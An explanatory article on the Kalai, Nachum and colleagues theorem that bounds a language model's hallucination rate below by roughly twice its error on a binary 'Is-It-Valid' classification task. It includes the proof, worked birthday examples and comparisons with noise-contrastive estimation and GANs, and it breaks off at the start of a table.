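# Reducing language model generation errors to binary validity classification

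## What does it mean to reduce a language model's errors to a yes-or-no question?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text. Some of what it produces is wrong, often while reading well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that relates the frequency of such errors to the simpler task of labelling a finished piece of text valid or erroneous. Producing only valid text in effect requires classifying every candidate output this way, because valid candidates must receive nearly all of the probability and erroneous ones nearly none. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can read off these classifications and check them. The error rate on this yes-or-no task sets a lower bound on the rate of wrong outputs.

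The lower bound on a model's error rate holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. Mistakes in the training text do contribute to false output, but Kalai and colleagues exclude this cause by assuming perfect data. They expect real data, which contains errors and half-truths, to make false output more common.

### Language models as probability distributions

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In one example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". To generate text, the program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen words gives the probability of the whole text, so a next-word predictor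 also defines a probability distribution over complete texts.

The same distribution can therefore be used for prediction or for generation, but the two uses have different requirements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence saying that a named woman had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a system that makes up whole sentences like this will almost always produce falsehoods, however natural they sound.

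Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model so that its distribution, written $\hat{p}$, comes close to the training distribution $p$, the one from which the pretraining text comes. Statisticians call this task density estimation. The usual measure of closeness is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to training text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

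Suppose a toy language has sixteen plausible texts, of which four are valid and equally common and twelve are false and never occur in the training distribution. A model that gives each valid text a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits, the lowest possible. A model that gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has a loss of 2.25 bits, and one that gives any of them a probability of zero has an infinite loss. The loss is calculated from the probabilities of texts that occur, so false text raises it only by taking probability away from those texts.

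Pretraining produces a base model. Developers usually then train it further, for instance on instructions paired with suitable responses. The chatbots that most people use have gone through this post-training. The theorem is mainly informative about base models, because post-training can change the relation between $\hat{p}$ and $p$ that the bound depends on.

A hallucination is a plausible but false output. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-source model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Hallucinations are only one kind of error, and the preprint also lists a misspelled greeting and a wrong count of the letters in a word. The theorem covers all of these because it applies to any division of the plausible texts into a valid set and an error set.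 It does not specify how to divide them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, compares this with the theory of image classification, which applies to telling dogs from cats without specifying how to label pictures that contain both.

### Classification, and what a reduction proves

Binary classification means sorting items into two groups. A classifier that separates valid texts from erroneous ones can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a valid text labelled erroneous, and a false alarm is an erroneous text labelled valid. If a classifier is given 1,000 valid and 1,000 erroneous texts, and it rejects 150 of the valid ones and accepts 50 of the erroneous ones, its miss rate is 15 percent, its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, and its overall error rate is 10 percent.

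Researchers know a good deal about why classifiers fail, and no method can solve some classification problems. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language post that accompanied the preprint, gives the example of pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of labelled photographs, but it can't learn to predict the pets' birthdays, even from photographs labelled with them, because the images don't contain that information. A base model would seem to face an even harder task than a classifier, since pretraining gives it only text to imitate, with none marked as false.

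The proof applies this knowledge about classifiers to language models through a reduction, an argument that turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) surveys reductions in machine learning, where people usually use them to build programs. In its standard example, a program has to assign each item to one of $k$ categories, and the designer trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each category. If these classifiers have an average error rate of $\epsilon$, the combined program has an error rate of at most $(k-1)\epsilon$. With ten categories and an average error rate of 1 percent, that limit is 9 percent.

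The same guarantee also implies that if every program errs at least 9 percent of the time on a ten-category problem, no set of yes-or-no classifiers for it can have an average error rate below 1 percent. A reduction can therefore show that one problem is hard because another is, which is how it is used here. Kalai and colleagues show how to turn any language model into a classifier of valid and erroneous text, with no extra training, by comparing the probability it gives a text with a fixed threshold. A good enough generator would therefore yield a good classifier. Under certain conditions, this means that no good generator can exist where no good classifier can, as with the birthdays of strangers.

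Classification reduces to generation, so generation is the harder of the two, at least in this sense. To the authors' knowledge, nobody had previously reduced supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) to density estimation, which uses no labels.

### Three models that never err

Without the conditions, the claim is false. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) states the theorem roughly, then objects that it can't be true because a model could output "I don't know" every time and never hallucinate. A model that repeats a randomly chosen training example also makes no errors, provided the training text is error-free. The perfect model, with $\hat{p} = p$, makes no errors either, because the training distribution never produces them.

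A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, because an abstention counts as valid, but it is useless as a density estimator. Suppose "I don't know" is one of the four valid texts in the toy language. The model gives it a probability of 1 and the other three a probability of zero, so its cross-entropy loss is infinite and pretraining would never produce it.

The memorising model's failure is less obvious because it performs very well on its own training data. Suppose the training data contain only three of the four valid texts. The model gives each of these a probability of 1/3 and the fourth zero. Since the fourth makes up a quarter of all future text, the loss is again infinite. Lecture slides from Wellesley College show how severe this problem is in real language. Shakespeare's works contain about 29,000 different words, which can form some 844 million two-word sequences,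 but 99.96 percent of those never occur in the works. A model that only counts pairs gives zero probability to any new text containing one of the missing pairs.

The natural fix is to reserve some probability for texts the model has not seen. If the model in the toy language gives 3/4 of its probability to the three texts it has seen and spreads the remaining 1/4 evenly over the other thirteen, its loss becomes finite, at about 2.9 bits. But twelve of those thirteen texts are false, so about 23 percent of the model's outputs are now errors (12/13 of 1/4). To do better, it would have to put the reserved probability on the one unseen text that is valid, which requires some way of telling valid texts from false ones. The yes-or-no question therefore arises as soon as a model goes beyond its training data.

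Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, make this last point precise within the framework of Kalai and Vempala. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data are all true, a model that hallucinates must also innovate, which is why the memoriser does not hallucinate. The converse, that a model that innovates will with high probability hallucinate, is harder to prove. It assumes that facts are rare among the possible statements and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The second assumption is strong. It fits strangers' birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model may well produce a correct sum that appears nowhere in its training data.

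A perfect model has the lowest possible loss and makes no errors, so no theorem can rule it out on the grounds that good density estimation and truthfulness conflict. Learning the training distribution to within $\varepsilon$ in total variation guarantees an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, but getting that rate low this way takes a huge amount of data. Being within $\varepsilon$ in total variation means that the learned and true probabilities of any set of outcomes differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For a distribution over $d$ possible outcomes, *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) gives a sample size on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ as sufficient. According to *$\ell_p$ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014), a learner cannot in general manage with fewer samples than that order.

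For a language, $d$ is the number of possible texts. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words gives $10^{30}$ ten-word strings. Even if one in a trillion of these were plausible, $10^{18}$ would remain, and pushing the error rate below 1 percent with this method would take on the order of $10^{22}$ sample sentences. Stanford University's *N-gram Language Models*, a set of teaching slides, rejects estimating sentence probabilities by counting for the same reason: "Too many possible sentences!" Working language models need far less data because they use patterns. A model that has learned English spelling doesn't need to see every correctly spelled sentence, for example, but learning patterns doesn't reduce the data needed for facts that follow no pattern.

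The theorem therefore has to exclude the abstaining model and the memoriser, but not the perfect model, by assuming a property that real base models can be expected to have. Kalai and colleagues assume a weak form of calibration, which means, loosely, that the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. The perfect model is also calibrated, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. When false texts vastly outnumber valid ones, a perfect generator also makes a nearly perfect classifier, so the lower bound on its error rate drops to about zero.

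### The theorem's history and its informal statement

The link between calibration and hallucination is older than the reduction. Kalai and Vempala posted a first theorem in November 2023, and the conference version, Kalai and Vempala (2024), appeared at the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing that June. They considered arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, and showed that a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate of at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. Their setting had no prompts or abstentions. The preprint of 4 September 2025 added both and recovered the earlier bound as a special case of the reduction to classification. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed article online on 22 April 2026, under a new title that emphasizes the paper's other argument, that common benchmarks reward guessing. The basic result without prompts is Corollary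 1 in the preprint and Theorem 1 in *Nature*, while the version with prompts is Theorem 1 in the preprint and Theorem 2 in *Nature*. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, cites both the 2024 and 2025 papers as attempts to understand why even the most sophisticated models still routinely produce false information.

In its informal version, which Kalai and colleagues print in words in the *Nature* article, the result is a single inequality:

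$$\text{generation error rate} \;\gtrsim\; 2 \times \text{IIV misclassification rate}$$

The generation error rate is the probability that an output sampled from the model is an error. IIV stands for "Is-It-Valid", the task of labelling texts as valid or not when half are valid and half are errors picked at random. The misclassification rate is the share of these texts mislabelled by a classifier built from the model's own probabilities. If that classifier mislabels 10 percent of the texts, then roughly 20 percent or more of the model's outputs will be errors. The sign $\gtrsim$ means "at least roughly", and the bound is informative when the model is calibrated and the possible errors far outnumber the valid outputs.

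## How is any language model turned into a classifier of valid and invalid outputs?

The misclassification rate in the inequality belongs to a classification problem that Kalai and colleagues constructed. They divide a finite set of plausible texts, $\mathcal{X}$, into two nonempty, disjoint sets, the valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and the errors $\mathcal{E}$. In the preprint, valid texts include "There are 2 D's in LADDER" and an admission of not knowing someone's birthday, while errors include "Greatings. How kan eye help?" and a wrong birthday. For studying hallucination, the error set would contain every plausible text with at least one falsehood.

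The generation error rate is the total probability that the model assigns to the error set, $\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$. The theorem assumes that the training distribution contains no errors, so $p(\mathcal{E}) = 0$.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

To produce an example for the IIV problem, toss a fair coin. On heads, draw a text from the training distribution, which is certain to be valid, and label it +. On tails, pick a member of the error set, with every member equally likely, and label it −. The probability that a given text $x$ turns up is therefore

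$$D(x) = \frac{1}{2}\,p(x) \ \text{ for a valid text}, \qquad D(x) = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \ \text{ for an error}$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of texts in the error set. A valid sentence that people write often will turn up often, whereas a popular misconception is no more likely to turn up than an outlandish falsehood.

The restriction to plausible texts matters because most strings of letters are gibberish. If the error set contained them, a uniform draw from it would nearly always produce gibberish, and a classifier could score almost perfectly just by spotting it. Kalai and colleagues note that their theorem still holds if nonsense strings form a third group, where they count as errors when the model generates them but never appear among the IIV examples.

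The language model becomes a classifier by means of a single comparison:

$$\hat{f}(x) = + \ \text{ exactly when } \ \hat{p}(x) > \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}$$

All other texts get the label −. A program can usually compute $\hat{p}(x)$ quickly, but nobody could find $|\mathcal{E}|$ by counting the plausible errors in a real language. The classifier is meant for use in the proof, which requires only that this number exists.

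The threshold $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the probability with which a uniform draw from the error set produces any particular error. The classifier therefore accepts a text when the model gives it more probability than such a draw would give to an error. Bayes' rule shows why this is a sensible place to draw the line. Suppose someone has to label an IIV example and takes the model's distribution as a description of valid text. On that assumption, the probability that the example is valid is

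$$\frac{\hat{p}(x)}{\hat{p}(x) + 1/|\mathcal{E}|}$$

The probability that $x$ is valid is more than one half exactly when $\hat{p}(x)$ is above the threshold. A text with four times the threshold probability has an 80 percent chance of being valid, and one with a quarter of the threshold probability has a 20 percent chance. The assumption is wrong wherever the model assigns probability to errors, and if it assigns an error more than the threshold probability, the classifier labels that error as valid.

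The IIV error rate is the probability that the classifier's label differs from the correct one, $f(x)$:

$$\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\hat{f}(x) \neq f(x)\right]$$

Half of the examples are valid and half are errors, so this is the plain average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

Every text in the IIV problem has one correct label, because the valid set and the error set don't overlap. A classifier that knew all the labels would therefore make no mistakes. This isn't possible in every classification problem. If a doctor has to tell two diseases apart by temperature alone, and some patients with each disease have a temperature of 38.5 °C, any rule will misdiagnose some of them. In the IIV problem, the model's classifier makes mistakes because the model has failed to learn something or cannot represent it, with one small exception. Even the perfect model, $\hat{p}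 = p$, labels valid texts as errors if they are so rare that their probability does not exceed the threshold, but these can make up at most a share $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of all valid text.

### A thousand birthdays

A language whose only sentences state the birthday of one of 1,000 people, always in the same format, has 365,000 possible sentences, ignoring leap years and leaving out "I don't know". One sentence per person is true, so $|\mathcal{V}| = 1{,}000$ and $|\mathcal{E}| = 364{,}000$. The training distribution gives each true sentence a probability of 1/1,000, and the threshold is 1/364,000.

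Suppose a model has learned 800 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 200. It gives each of the 800 true sentences the right probability, 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 73,000 possible sentences about the other 200 people, so each of these sentences gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold.

| Sentences | Number | Model's probability for each | Classifier's label | Result |
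|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, about the 800 people | 800 | 1/1,000 | valid | correct |
| False, about the 800 people | 291,200 | 0 | erroneous | correct |
| True, about the 200 people | 200 | 1/365,000 | erroneous | miss |
| False, about the 200 people | 72,800 | 1/365,000 | erroneous | correct |

The classifier rejects 200 of the 1,000 true sentences, a miss rate of 0.2. It accepts no false ones, so its false-alarm rate is 0 and its overall error rate is 0.1. Given 2,000 IIV examples, it would mislabel about 200, all of them true sentences about people whose birthdays the model has not learned. About 19.9 percent of the sentences the same model generates are false (72,800 out of 365,000), which is about twice the classifier's error rate.

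The error rate would be 0.1 whichever side of the threshold 1/365,000 fell on. If the classifier accepted all 73,000 uncertain sentences instead, it would miss no true sentences, but it would accept 72,800 of the 364,000 false ones. Its false-alarm rate would be 0.2, and its error rate would again be 0.1. Accepting only some of the uncertain sentences would give the same expected error rate, because for someone who doesn't know the birthdays, each extra sentence accepted lowers the expected miss rate by exactly as much as it raises the expected false-alarm rate.

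Only information about the 200 people can lower the error rate. If the model had learned that none of them was born in December, it would spread the 0.2 probability over 66,800 sentences, giving each 1/334,000. That is above the threshold, so the classifier would now accept them all. Its false-alarm rate would be 18.3 percent and its miss rate zero, so its error rate would be about 9.1 percent, an improvement of less than one percentage point.

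### Earlier links between generating and classifying

Statisticians were already using classifiers to estimate distributions well before this theorem. *Unsupervised Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Hastie and colleagues (2009), describes a method that looks a lot like the IIV problem. The statistician mixes real data with an equally weighted sample from a reference distribution $g_0$, for example a uniform one, and labels each item by where it came from. A classifier then learns $\mu(x)$, the probability that $x$ is real data, and the unknown density follows from it:

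$$g(x) = g_0(x)\,\frac{\mu(x)}{1 - \mu(x)}$$

In the toy language of sixteen texts, four of them valid and equally common, a uniform reference gives every text a probability of 1/16. The ideal classifier gives each valid text an 80 percent chance of being real data, and the formula turns this into $1/16 \times 0.8/0.2 = 1/4$, the correct probability. The classifier still makes mistakes because a quarter of the reference sample is valid text, which it can't distinguish from real data. The IIV problem avoids this overlap by drawing its negative examples only from the errors.

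Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, developed the idea into a general way of fitting models. The model's density $p_m$ and a known noise density $p_n$ define a classifier. With equal amounts of data and noise, the classifier gives $x$ a probability of $p_m(x)/(p_m(x) + p_n(x))$ of being data. Training adjusts $p_m$ until this classifier separates data from noise as well as it can. The classifier rates $x$ as more likely data than noise whenever $p_m(x) > p_n(x)$. With uniformly drawn errors as the noise, the same rule turns $\hat{p}$ into an IIV classifier.

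Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, recommend noise that resembles the data in some respect, because the model may learn little about the data's structure if the two are too easy to tell apart. *Calibrating simplified vine copulas with a noise contrastive estimation approach* (2026) uses noise-contrastive estimation with modern classifiers to correct statistical models of the dependence among many variables.

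A generative adversarial network also contains a classifier. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two competing neural networks, a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that estimates whether a sample came from the training data or the generator. For a fixed generator with distribution $p_g$, the best discriminator assigns a sample $x$ the probability $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$ of being real.

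The discriminator's probability is the chance that a sample came from the data rather than the generator, regardless of whether it is true. If a generator produces a true sentence twice as often as it occurs in the data, the best discriminator gives that sentence a one-in-three chance of coming from the data. Once the generator matches the data exactly, the best discriminator assigns every sample a probability of 1/2. In the IIV problem, a perfect generator instead yields a nearly perfect classifier, provided errors far outnumber valid texts, because the negative examples come from a fixed set of errors rather than from the generator's output.

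Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, describes noise-contrastive estimation and generative adversarial networks as "based on a reduction to binary classification". Both methods use classification to estimate a density. Kalai and colleagues go in the other direction, from a density estimator to a classifier, and believe this direction to be new. The conversion itself is familiar, since noise-contrastive estimation also builds a classifier from a model's density, but it uses the classifier to train the model. Kalai and colleagues use theirs to prove a lower bound on the model's errors.

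Haupt (2025) points out in *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a set of slides for a session at Stanford, that a bound of this kind is only as informative as the evidence that the classification problem is hard. Haupt thinks the paper makes a good case that the correction terms in the inequality are small, but finds it less clear how convincing the claim is that classification is hard. The difficulty follows from the set-up in the case of the 200 missing birthdays, but needs a separate argument for other kinds of text.

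*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, by Hanneke, Kalai, Kamath and colleagues (2018), is the earlier work closest in subject. Its learner receives valid examples, as in pretraining, but can also query an oracle about whether any given text is invalid. The oracle could be the LaTeX compiler for typeset formulas or a person for ordinary sentences. The aim is to fit the data as well as possible while almost never producing anything invalid.

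Hanneke and colleagues found that this can take an enormous number of questions if the learner has to choose its answer from a fixed family of distributions. In one of their examples, each distribution in the family outputs 0 half the time and a number unique to that distribution the other half. Only one of those other numbers is valid, so the learner has to ask about them one by one to find it. But if the data consist only of zeros, a learner that may go outside the family can output 0 every time.

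Their general algorithm uses the same freedom and needs only a polynomial number of oracle queries. It fits the best distribution it can, samples from it, queries the oracle on whether each sample is valid, and fits again with the invalid ones excluded. If this hasn't produced a good enough distribution after a set number of rounds, the algorithm picks one of its earlier fits at random. It keeps an output of that fit only if some later fit could also have produced it, and otherwise substitutes a text known to be valid.

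With an oracle of this kind, the model in the birthday example could find any missing birthday in at most 364 questions by asking about one date after another. Pretraining involves no such questions, and the reduction uses labels of valid and invalid text only to define and score the classifier.

### Texts that are neither valid nor invalid

This classification assumes that every plausible text is either valid or erroneous, but much of what people ask language models to write can be partly correct. If a single falsehood makes a text an error, a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented. This rule also makes the error rate depend on length. If a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being true, about 18 percent of such biographies count as errors, although only 1 percent of the claims are false. Kalai and colleagues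 accept that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination here.

Ambiguous questions cause a different problem. In an example from the preprint, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones. Whether the answer is an error depends on what the user meant, which is in neither the question nor the answer, so no way of sorting question-answer pairs into valid and invalid can capture it. The preprint lists this as a limitation and suggests extending the framework with a hidden context that the model doesn't see but that is used to judge its answer.

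Researchers also disagree about what a hallucination is. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definition as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source, and notes that definitions vary between tasks. If a summary of a news article adds a true fact that the article doesn't mention, it is unfaithful to its source but contains no falsehood, so it would be a hallucination under the survey's definition but not under that of Kalai and colleagues.

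In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues say they "side-step these definitional tangles" by working with an abstract set of errors. The theorem holds however texts are divided into valid texts and errors, as long as the training distribution produces only valid texts. Two people who disagree about whether a slightly inaccurate biography is an error can therefore each apply the theorem to their own division. They will get different generation and IIV error rates, but the inequality will hold for both.

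The preprint also considers defining a hallucination as text that isn't grounded in the training data. If the training data are all true, no factual error can be grounded in them, so every factual error is a hallucination under this definition too, and the lower bound still applies.

The reply defends the theorem but doesn't help anyone who wants to measure how often a model hallucinates. They still have to decide which outputs count as errors, and the result can depend heavily on that decision, as the biographies with 20 claims show. The reply also doesn't bring degrees of error into the theorem, although applying the theorem repeatedly goes part of the way. A text can be counted as an error first if it contains at least one falsehood, then only if it contains at least two, and so on. The theorem applies each time, and the resulting error rates add up to the average number of falsehoods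 per text. The bounds tend to weaken with each step because texts move from the error set to the valid set. Hanneke and colleagues did allow for degrees in learning with an oracle. One of their algorithms still works when the oracle returns a number between 0 and 1, provided the learner has at least one fully valid output to fall back on, such as a dummy symbol for no answer.

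## Why is the generation error at least about twice the classification error?

The informal inequality leaves out two correction terms. In full, Theorem 1 of Kalai and colleagues is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

for any language model $\hat{p}$ and any training distribution $p$ that contains no errors. The first correction is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. The second, the calibration gap $\delta$, is the difference between the probability that the model gives to the set of texts above the threshold and the probability that the training distribution gives to the same set:

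$$\delta = \left|\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})\right|, \qquad \mathcal{T} = \left\{x : \hat{p}(x) > \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\right\}$$

The theorem applies no matter how the model was built or trained, whether it is a neural network, a table of word-pair counts, or a list of arbitrary probabilities. The proof is short and uses little more than the fact that probabilities add up to one.

### The proof

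The threshold divides the plausible texts into the set $\mathcal{T}$, which the classifier accepts, and the remaining set $\mathcal{B}$, which it rejects. Its misses are the valid texts in $\mathcal{B}$, and its false alarms are the errors in $\mathcal{T}$. The IIV error rate is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so twice the IIV error rate is their sum:

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = \underbrace{p(\mathcal{B} \cap \mathcal{V})}_{\text{miss rate}} + \underbrace{\frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{E}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}}_{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

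The generation error rate also has a part above the threshold and a part below it:

$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{E}) + \hat{p}(\mathcal{B} \cap \mathcal{E})$$

The proof shows that the part above the threshold is at least the false-alarm rate, and that the part below it is at least the miss rate minus the two corrections.

Above the threshold, the comparison works text by text. Each error that the classifier accepts adds $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to the IIV error rate, because that is how often this error turns up among the IIV examples. The model gives the same text a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, since otherwise the classifier would have rejected it. Each accepted error therefore adds more than twice as much to the generation error rate as to the IIV error rate. Summing over all the accepted errors gives

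$$\hat{p}(\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{E}) \;\ge\; \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{E}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}$$

This step explains why the IIV problem draws its errors uniformly. If popular misconceptions were drawn more often than other errors, accepting one could add a lot to the IIV error rate even if the model gave it a probability barely above the threshold.

Below the threshold, the classifier goes wrong on valid texts and the model goes wrong on false ones, so there is nothing to compare text by text. The proof compares totals instead. The training distribution gives no probability to errors, so the miss rate $p(\mathcal{B} \cap \mathcal{V})$ is simply $p(\mathcal{B})$. The model must give $\mathcal{B}$ nearly as much probability as this. Both distributions add up to one, so any surplus on $\mathcal{T}$ is a shortfall of the same size on $\mathcal{B}$, and the shortfall is at most $\delta$:

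$$\hat{p}(\mathcal{B}) \;\ge\; p(\mathcal{B}) - \delta$$

The model would do no harm by putting this probability on valid texts, but there is very little room for it there. No text in $\mathcal{B}$ has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid texts in the whole language, so the valid texts in $\mathcal{B}$ can absorb at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ between them. The rest falls on errors:

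$$\hat{p}(\mathcal{B} \cap \mathcal{E}) = \hat{p}(\mathcal{B}) - \hat{p}(\mathcal{B} \cap \mathcal{V}) \;\ge\; p(\mathcal{B}) - \delta - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}$$

Adding this to the inequality for the texts above the threshold gives the theorem.

In the birthday example, the 800 true sentences that the model has learned are above the threshold and everything else is below it. There are no false alarms, so the whole bound comes from the texts below the threshold. The training distribution and the model both assign these texts a total probability of 0.2, so $\delta = 0$. The model assigns only about 0.0005 of this to the 200 true sentences among them, and the rest is the generation error rate, $0.2 \times 364/365 \approx 0.1995$.

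The theorem's lower bound is $0.2 - 1{,}000/364{,}000 \approx 0.1973$. This is slightly below the actual rate because the proof's correction counts all 1,000 true sentences as if they were just below the threshold, when only 200 are. Counting only those 200 would raise the bound to 0.1995, which matches the actual rate to four decimal places.

### Where the factor of two comes from

With the miss rate and the false-alarm rate written out separately, the theorem contains no factor of two:

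$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The factor of two appears only because the IIV error rate is the average of the misclassification rates on valid text and on errors, which each make up half of the test. It doesn't mean that generating text is twice as hard as classifying it.

A different mix of valid texts and errors in the test would change the factor, even though the model would still produce the same false sentences at the same rate. The model in the birthday example has a miss rate of 20 percent and a false-alarm rate of zero. On the 50/50 test, its classifier mislabels 10 percent of the examples, about half the generation error rate. On a test with three errors for every valid text, the classifier would mislabel only 5 percent, and the generation error rate would be about four times as high. With three valid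 texts for every error, it would mislabel 15 percent, and the factor would be about 1.3.

Guessing also produces different error rates on the two tasks. Someone who labels IIV examples by tossing a coin will get half of them wrong, but someone who guesses a stranger's birthday will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A 50 percent error rate on classification therefore reflects the same complete lack of knowledge as an error rate of nearly 100 percent on generation.

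The proof deals only with the probabilities of complete texts, so it would be the same for a model that produced each text in a single step. ScienceAlert, a science news site, gave a different explanation, reporting that the error rate for generating sentences is at least twice the rate on a simple yes/no question "because mistakes can accumulate" as the model predicts one word after another. Mistakes may well accumulate in practice, but the factor of two doesn't come from that. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say explicitly that their analysis doesn't rely on next-word prediction. They argue that, from a purely statistical point of view, generating text word by word matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time, although they consider it tempting to blame hallucinations on openings, such as "Adam Kalai was born on", that the model can't complete correctly.

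The classifier answers the yes/no question in that report by comparing the sentence's probability with the threshold, not by asking the model whether the sentence is true. The model's answer to that direct question could be better or worse than this comparison.

### How tight the bound is

Kalai and colleagues call the constant 2 "relatively tight". The IIV error rate can be close to 1/2 when a concept is unlearnable, and the generation error rate cannot exceed 1, so any constant noticeably larger than 2 would make the inequality false.

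A model that has learned none of the 1,000 birthdays shows that the theorem's constant of 2 cannot be raised to 2.1. The model gives each of the 365,000 possible sentences the same probability, 1/365,000, which is just below the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects everything, so its miss rate is 1, its false-alarm rate is 0 and its IIV error rate is 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so $\delta = 0$. The theorem gives a lower bound of $1 - 1/364 \approx 0.99725$, and the generation error rate is $364/365 \approx 0.99726$. With a constant of 2.1, the bound would be about 1.05, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

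The IIV error rate can't go much above 1/2 when $\delta$ is small. An ordinary classifier can be wrong every time, for instance if someone swaps its labels, but one made from a language model has less freedom. Its miss rate is $1 - p(\mathcal{T})$. Its false-alarm rate is at most $\hat{p}(\mathcal{T})$, because every text it accepts uses up more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's probability. It follows that

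$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;\le\; 1 + \hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T}) \;\le\; 1 + \delta$$

With no calibration gap, the classifier is therefore never worse than a coin toss. For the classifier to be wrong nearly every time, the model would have to put nearly all its probability on a huge number of errors and almost none on valid text, which would make $\delta$ close to 1.

The same inequality limits how large the theorem's lower bound can be. Since $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \delta$ is at most 1, the bound can't exceed $1 - |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, whatever the model's classification error. In the talk on the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala explains the $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ correction with the extreme case in which everything is valid, so a model can't hallucinate. The theorem is already uninformative when there are as many valid texts as errors, because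 the bound is then at most zero.

The size of the correction depends on how many wrong answers there are for each right one. For exact birthdays it is 0.0027. Adding one "I don't know" sentence per person to the valid set would double it to 0.0055, which is still negligible. If the sentences gave only the birth month, each person would have eleven false sentences and one true one, and the correction would be 1/11, or about 0.09. For a model that lacks this information about 200 of the 1,000 people, the bound would be about 0.11, but the actual error rate would be about 0.18. If the sentences gave only the half of the year, the correction would be 1 and the bound would be zero, even though the model would still be wrong 10 percent of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, where there may be only one wrong answer.

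The bound can also be loose because the proof counts each error above the threshold as if its probability were exactly $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, when it may be much higher. For the birthday model that has ruled out December, the false-alarm rate is 18.3 percent and there are no misses, so the lower bound is about 18.0 percent. The model's actual generation error rate is 19.9 percent. The gap is small here because the probabilities are only just above the threshold. It can be very large if a model concentrates its probability on a few false sentences, so a low IIV error rate doesn't guarantee a low generation error rate.

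### Only excess probability above the threshold weakens the bound

The definition of $\delta$ treats too much probability above the threshold and too little as equivalent, but they have opposite effects on the error rate. The proof needs $\delta$ only to limit how far the model's probability for $\mathcal{B}$ can fall short of the training distribution's, and a shortfall there means an excess on $\mathcal{T}$. If the model instead gives $\mathcal{T}$ too little probability, then $\mathcal{B}$ gets too much, and the additional probability falls almost entirely on errors. Keeping the sign of the difference gives a version of the theorem that is never weaker and sometimes much stronger:

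$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \left(\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})\right)$$

Suppose four models have learned the same 800 birthdays but give different total probabilities to the 800 true sentences. Each model divides that total equally among the true sentences and spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the other 364,200 sentences. The training distribution gives the 800 true sentences a total probability of 0.8.

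| Model's probability for the 800 sentences | $\delta$ | Bound from Theorem 1 | Bound with the sign kept | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
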